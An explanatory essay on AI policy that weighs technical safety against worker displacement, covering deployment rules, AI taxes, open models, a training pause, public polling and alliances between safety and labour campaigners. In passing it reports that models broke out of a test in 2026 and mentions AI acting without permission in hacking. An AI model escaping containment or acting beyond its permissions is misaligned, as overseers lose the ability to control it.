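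None of these rules would help the clerk financially, and few of the buffers would make a model safer. A government can pursue both kinds of policy but give one more attention. The White House has set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, a former US attorney, to plan responses to threats from very advanced AI. The Mint opinion piece *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* welcomes the new force but argues that retraining and support for displaced workers deserve just as much attention.

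### Where the policies help or hinder each other

The table compares the main measures by their likely effect on each problem.

| Measure | Effect on technical failure | Effect on displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Slower or staged deployment across an industry | Reduces harm, because faults appear while few people depend on the system | Gives current staff time to adjust |
| Human review of sensitive decisions | Reduces errors if reviewers have time to think | Saves a small number of jobs |
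| Reports from developers on how customers use their models | Reveals failures | Shows which workers may need help |
| Testing and security rules | Reduces failures | None directly, but reliable AI can replace more people |
| Unemployment and wage insurance | None | Replaces part of lost income |
| Taxes on AI use | Small; may discourage automated checks | Raises money and slows automation |
| Open models | Makes a dangerous model almost impossible to withdraw | Spreads profits but makes it cheaper to replace staff |

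Requiring developers to report may be the easiest measure to agree on. Anthropic supports requiring AI companies, including itself, to report how customers use their models and how this affects workers. A company that already has to report serious incidents could send both kinds of information through the same channel, although different people would need to read each kind.

Human review can serve both aims badly if nobody specifies what the reviewer must do. Suppose the retailer keeps one clerk to approve 1,000 of the agent's decisions in an eight-hour day. She has about 29 seconds for each, so she will probably approve nearly all of them. The company can say a human is in charge, but customers get little protection and 399 clerks have still lost their jobs.

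Taxes on AI use could create a small conflict. Developers often charge by the token, a unit of text of about a word or less, and a group of Democrats in the House of Representatives has proposed a tax on tokens that would rise with unemployment. The tax would also apply to an AI system that the retailer uses to check the refund agent's work. If each check costs 10 cents, a 20% tax adds 2 cents. In the earlier example, cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% saves the retailer $4 per refund, so it would keep paying for the checks. The tax matters more when someone other than the employer bears the losses from mistakes. A government could avoid the problem by exempting safety checks.

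The conflict over open models is more serious. Hazra and colleagues recommend openness so that a few companies don't take all the gains. But once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't get it back if someone finds a dangerous fault. Limiting the most powerful models to a few closely supervised companies makes accidents easier to control but helps those companies keep the profits. Taxing the profits, or giving the public a stake in the companies, would share the money without releasing the models. A government that wants strict control of frontier AI therefore has an extra reason to think about who owns it.

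### Would a pause help workers?

Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He gave security and alignment as the reasons, not jobs, and said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research would continue. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable.

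The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect could plausibly be that small if Anthropic's other research continues and its competitors don't stop.

The estimate gives a rough sense of how much a delay could help workers, though it isn't about jobs. If the retailer can't replace its clerks until some future model arrives, a clerk on $50,000 would earn about $5,800 more before losing her job if that model came the full six weeks later, or about $400 to $600 more if it came two or three working days later. In practice she might gain nothing, because companies have already replaced call-centre staff with current models. Pausing the release of new models affects employers more directly than delaying training, but employers can still use the old ones.

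A pause also helps workers only if somebody uses the time. Six weeks is less time than many states needed to start paying emergency benefits during the pandemic, and far too little for the clerk to train as a nurse. During a two-year pause across the whole industry, Congress could repair unemployment insurance and researchers could work on alignment. But most of the displacement from existing models would continue, and Congress might do nothing until the pause was nearly over.

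Several people who want to protect workers don't want to slow AI development. Autor said of the pro-worker plan, "We are not advocating for slowing things down", and explained that the question was which direction to push the technology. In Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*, Gina Raimondo, whose organisation helped count the missing white-collar jobs, argues against both slowing development and basic income. She would rather change how the country trains workers and helps them move between jobs.

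Workers have more to gain from slower deployment, but one company can do little to bring that about by itself. Anthropic argued in June that rules on the pace of displacement must apply to every firm, because one that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others. The retailer would have the same problem if its rivals replaced their clerks faster. A rule for the whole industry removes that disadvantage, though customers would wait longer for lower prices, and foreign competitors might not have to follow it.

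In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call for governments to focus instead on reforming institutions. They describe AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast it affects society will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They consider societal resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Examples would include a better benefits system and a hospital that could keep working after an AI-assisted cyberattack.

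This approach is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to decide which framing is right. In a study of AI and the federal budget, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner similarly conclude that policies that work in several scenarios would be especially valuable. But resilience is no help after extinction, so it can't replace work on controlling the most advanced systems. Institutions also take years to reform. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. If that happens soon, governments may need a long, coordinated pause to give the reforms time to work.

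## Which framing wins public attention and political support?

More Americans see a high risk of mass job loss from AI than of human extinction, and this remained true after the alarming incidents of 2026. Fear of AI hacking into computers ranks above both. Worries about job loss and extinction have not yet led to much federal law. The boldest plan in Congress concerns superintelligence, and the local ballots on AI in November 2026 were about whether to build data centres.

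### Does talk of extinction distract people?

According to *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* complained in 2023 that talk of a future AI doomsday drew attention away from present risks. The signatories of the Bletchley letter made a similar point. In September 2026, Lance Ulanoff wrote in TechRadar's *Forget AI ending humanity* that the extinction story had "monopolized public discourse" and that people might be ignoring more immediate concerns such as jobs.

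*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

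Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be.

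The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. If the headlines distracted people, the ratings for immediate harms should have fallen. The values in the last column are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
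| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
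| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Only one result suggests that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In Study 2, people who read them thought immediate harms would matter less, but the evidence for this just missed the usual threshold. The result did not appear in Study 3, which is the better test because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement. In the earlier studies, each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind.

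In Study 3, people also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Job losses were among the harms that worried participants most, along with bias and misinformation.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a forum post, treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of alertness to present problems. Participants read only a few headlines in one sitting, which is a weak substitute for years of news coverage. They also rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another.

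### Can it distract a government?

Institutions have to choose between issues in a way that the participants did not. Suppose a congressional committee can hold ten hearings on AI in a year. After hearing about extinction, its members could become more worried about it and stay just as worried about jobs, yet still give it six hearings that would otherwise have gone to employment. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They say the experiments are evidence against the idea that individuals are distracted, but leave open what happens to funding, political agendas and regulation.

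Swoboda and colleagues examined the complaint that talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms. For each of four effects that such talk is supposed to have, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention from those harms.

- **It feeds hype and investment.** Investment did surge, but they think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry.
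- **It lets technology executives dominate policy and argue for regulating themselves.** Executives have long had this kind of influence in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down.
- **It lets companies steer discussion towards the future.** There is little evidence that they consistently do. Google, for example, publicly called its image generator's biased results unacceptable and took the feature offline.
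- **It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.** California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic harm.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the complaint is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. They also cite evidence that interest in AI ethics, and funding for organisations that work on it, held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread.

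That evidence doesn't rule out the possibility that attention to present harms would have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Most of their examples concern bias and deepfakes. Job loss appears mainly as one item in President Biden's executive order, so their analysis provides little evidence about whether displaced workers in particular lost out. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. The examples are public and anyone can check them, but the institute has an interest in the conclusion.

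### What people fear most

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (April 2026) reported that existential risk ranked last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group in a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants more public involvement in AI. The foundation's own research shows a slightly different result.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which people were about as worried about losing control of AI as about its effect on jobs. Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. It found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Concern about losing control of AI was also around 60%, in this survey and others.

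In an October 2025 test of campaign messages, jobs was the most compelling theme and existential risk the least. The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They asked 1,063 Americans 15 questions each, and in every question people chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Children came second overall. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth.

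This kind of test ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if people find them all convincing. With only three messages per theme, the wording also matters a great deal. One odd line about an AI therapist lowered the overall score for mental health. The test can help someone write a leaflet, but it doesn't show that people are unconcerned about extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction is a poor campaign message partly because people struggle to connect it with their own lives. They contrast it with nuclear war, which was easier to imagine in 1983, when many people still remembered bombed cities. If they are right, real incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in of 2026 should make loss of control easier to imagine too. Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that a researcher also resigned from Anthropic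 in September, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives".

Several polls asked about AI that autumn. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results of a national poll published on September 30. In October, ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked about several dangers in one poll, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The table also includes an earlier survey on jobs, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

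| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 (3,488 adults) | Will AI lead to more or fewer US jobs over the next 20 years? | 71% fewer, 5% more |
| Politico, September 2026 (2,064 adults) | How great is the risk that AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
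| ABC, *Washington Post* and Ipsos, October 2026 | Is there a high risk of this happening as AI grows? | 73% hacking of secure systems, 65% loss of many jobs, 62% people unable to decide things without AI, 54% more inequality, 33% extinction |

The share of Americans who seem to fear extinction ranges from 17% to 73%, depending on the question. A person can be "somewhat concerned" about something she thinks very unlikely, so Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't mean that nearly three-quarters of the country expects a catastrophe.

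The October poll gives the best ranking because it used the same wording for every danger. A month after the most intense coverage of extinction so far, about twice as many people saw a high risk of mass job loss as saw a high risk of extinction. This is evidence against Ulanoff's theory that attention to extinction was crowding out attention to jobs. Concern about jobs had also been rising before the autumn. In 2024, 64% of the adults Pew surveyed expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, and among those under 30 the share rose from 61% to 73% in two years.

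Hacking ranked first, and technical safety work tries to prevent it, whether criminals direct the AI or the AI acts without permission. The technical framing therefore does at least as well as the economic one when it means something as concrete as a break-in. One poll can't show whether the Hugging Face incident is why hacking ranked first. People seem to worry more about humans than about machines. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found the same order.

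The concern that ranks first can depend on which options a survey lists. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reports a study of 16 concerns in which the top three were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Neither job loss nor extinction made the top three.

Fear of extinction may also be becoming more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) may help explain this. The firm tested a message that cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and it worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives.

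Warnings about job loss have broader appeal than warnings about inequality. In the October poll, majorities in every party and income group saw a high risk of job loss. Two-thirds of Democrats saw a high risk that AI would increase inequality, but only 36% of Republicans did. A campaign for a safety net could therefore win or lose conservatives depending on whether it talks about lost jobs or unequal wealth.

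Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards is far more popular than slowing or pausing development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported such a requirement even if it slowed development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% of the 1,277 adults in a September Reuters/Ipsos survey said slowing development would be a good thing, while 13% said it would be a bad thing. In Politico's poll, 48% favoured a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. Engagious found that people supported all six of the safeguards it first tested whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners may be able to win support for rules without persuading people that AI could cause extinction.

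### Should the two campaigns join forces?

People can express support in a poll without giving anything up, and politicians often ignore that support when voters care more about other issues. In the 2025 Seismic survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that lobbyists and officials decide policy when an issue ranks this low. The AI industry is well prepared to influence those decisions. Leading the Future, a network of political funds, has reported raising more than $75 million.

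Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left for the campaign group Humans First, thinks AI safety can match such influence only by joining with people who have other grievances. He told Transformer that people at the protests that matter will be there because of jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Worrying about these things "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", he said, meaning the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. He expects Congress to pass something on AI eventually, and thinks the groups that organise will shape it.

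John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but is willing to take "side roads" to prevent it, such as campaigning alongside parents worried about chatbots and neighbours worried about data centres. He considers the present approach a failure, and low turnout at protests gives that view some support. A march against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

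Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, rejects a mass movement. He fears that a campaign about every AI concern would drop the risk of extinction, which he thinks should be its central concern. The demands that draw crowds, such as a halt to data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both.

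Sherman's own career shows how that could happen. The Center for AI Safety hired him to run its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. The Center had to distance itself from the remarks, though none of its researchers had made them. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would want AI shut down.

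McCoy and Leicht partly disagree about what kind of support is needed. Leicht's approach may be enough to pass testing requirements that most people already favour and that experts can explain to a few legislators. Stopping a profitable industry from building its next product would take far more political power, and experts have little on their own.

### What the campaigns have won

Leicht's fear has not come true so far in the most prominent joint efforts. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, begins its list of concerns with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" and ends it with extinction. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, once Donald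 Trump's chief strategist. The list included extinction as well as jobs, though a statement is easy to sign and nobody had to give anything up.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. According to *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026), it would also pause advanced AI research until the United States had a strict safety regime, and direct the government to seek international treaties. Sanders has spent his career campaigning for workers, so a populist movement has evidently adopted the concerns of safety researchers.

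If anything, the economic demands are the ones at risk in this alliance. A ban on superintelligence would not stop employers from replacing staff with today's models or provide a safety net.

Anger about power held the alliance together in public. Sanders and Bannon both headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington that September. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, Sanders complained there that a handful of the world's richest people had made nearly all the decisions about AI, with almost no public input. Workers who fear for their jobs and researchers who fear for humanity can both agree with that. But President Trump rejected the idea of a ban, and the announced proposal was still far from becoming law.

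Part of the left also refuses to join. Many of its writers dismiss talk of extinction as "criti-hype". The technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined the term in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make this case in their book *The AI Con*, where they describe AI as elaborate autocomplete. After the September warnings, the British writer Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit".

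Phillips, a socialist himself, replied in *Jacobin* that a real wolf does come in the story of the boy who cried wolf, and that false alarms are dangerous because people stop listening before it arrives. He pointed out that many of those calling for precautions are independent academics, regulators and whistleblowers with nothing to sell. The public seems closer to his view than to Seymour's. In Politico's poll, only 26% thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt.

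The clearest victories at the ballot box came from a different campaign, the one against data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures about them in 10 states on November 3, 2026. Voters nearly always sided against the industry, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

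McCoy can fairly say that campaigners get this result when they start from problems people already have. But the votes don't show that these voters would support a ban on superintelligence or pay for wage insurance. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes opposition to data centres and fear of extinction as "two distinct channels". A town that keeps out a data centre protects its own water supply, but a company can train the same model somewhere else and sell it to the same employers. The ballots therefore support McCoy's view of how to get people to vote, but also Leicht's doubts about whether the result is good safety policy.

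### Using job loss to win a ban

Sherman's indirect strategies would at least address problems he wants to fix. In *Automation and Its Discontents* (*Philosophy of AI*), Sterri and Skjelbred consider the much harsher strategy of letting mass job loss happen so that angry workers will force governments to ban advanced AI.

Sterri and Skjelbred respond to a proposal by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne to let AI accidents happen and use them as warnings to win a ban. They object that this could mean allowing serious harm. The plan might also fail, because companies could call a small accident a fixable glitch, a very large one might come too late, and there might be no warning at all. They think job loss would be harder to explain away, and that trade unions are better able than a small group of safety experts to organise across borders.

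For this to work, job losses must come quickly. If AI replaces people slowly, some will find new work, governments will offer small concessions, and others will blame themselves for not learning new skills. Seismic's focus groups support that last point, since people cared a great deal about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the problem with politics. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". They conclude that safety campaigners might have to support faster automation in the short run and oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI and basic income.

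They call the strategy "ethically dubious" and discuss several objections to it. It may be wrong to allow serious harm to workers to prevent a catastrophe that might never happen. Mass unemployment could also make a catastrophe more likely by increasing the number of skilled, angry people willing to misuse AI, bringing authoritarian governments to power, or raising the risk of war.

They reply to the ethical objection that society normally allows employers to replace workers with machines, largely because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. That defence doesn't fit a plan meant to stop AI's progress, because workers would suffer the losses and might never see many of the gains. Society's tolerance of automation also doesn't justify blocking unemployed people's benefits to keep them angry. The plan depends on workers suffering, whereas an employer who replaces 400 clerks just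 wants cheaper refunds.

They answer the objection that slowing automation would be kinder by arguing that workers won't unite before the threat is clear. They add that a ban on using AI would leave companies free to keep developing it, so much more powerful systems would arrive all at once when the ban eventually ended. This second point is a good reason to restrict development as well as deployment, as the Sanders–Casar plan would, but not to make displacement worse.

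An uprising over lost jobs may also come too late, because AI could become dangerous before employers have adopted it widely enough to cause one. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will keep paying for more powerful models only if companies can sell the earlier ones, so they expect automation to come first. But in 2026, models broke out of a test and Sanders called for a ban while US unemployment was still low.

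The plan also depends on secrecy. Some campaigners would have to speed up automation while others organised the workers it hurt, and Sterri and Skjelbred admit that the strategy could be self-defeating if people found out. A union would have little reason to march with safety campaigners who had helped take away its members' benefits.
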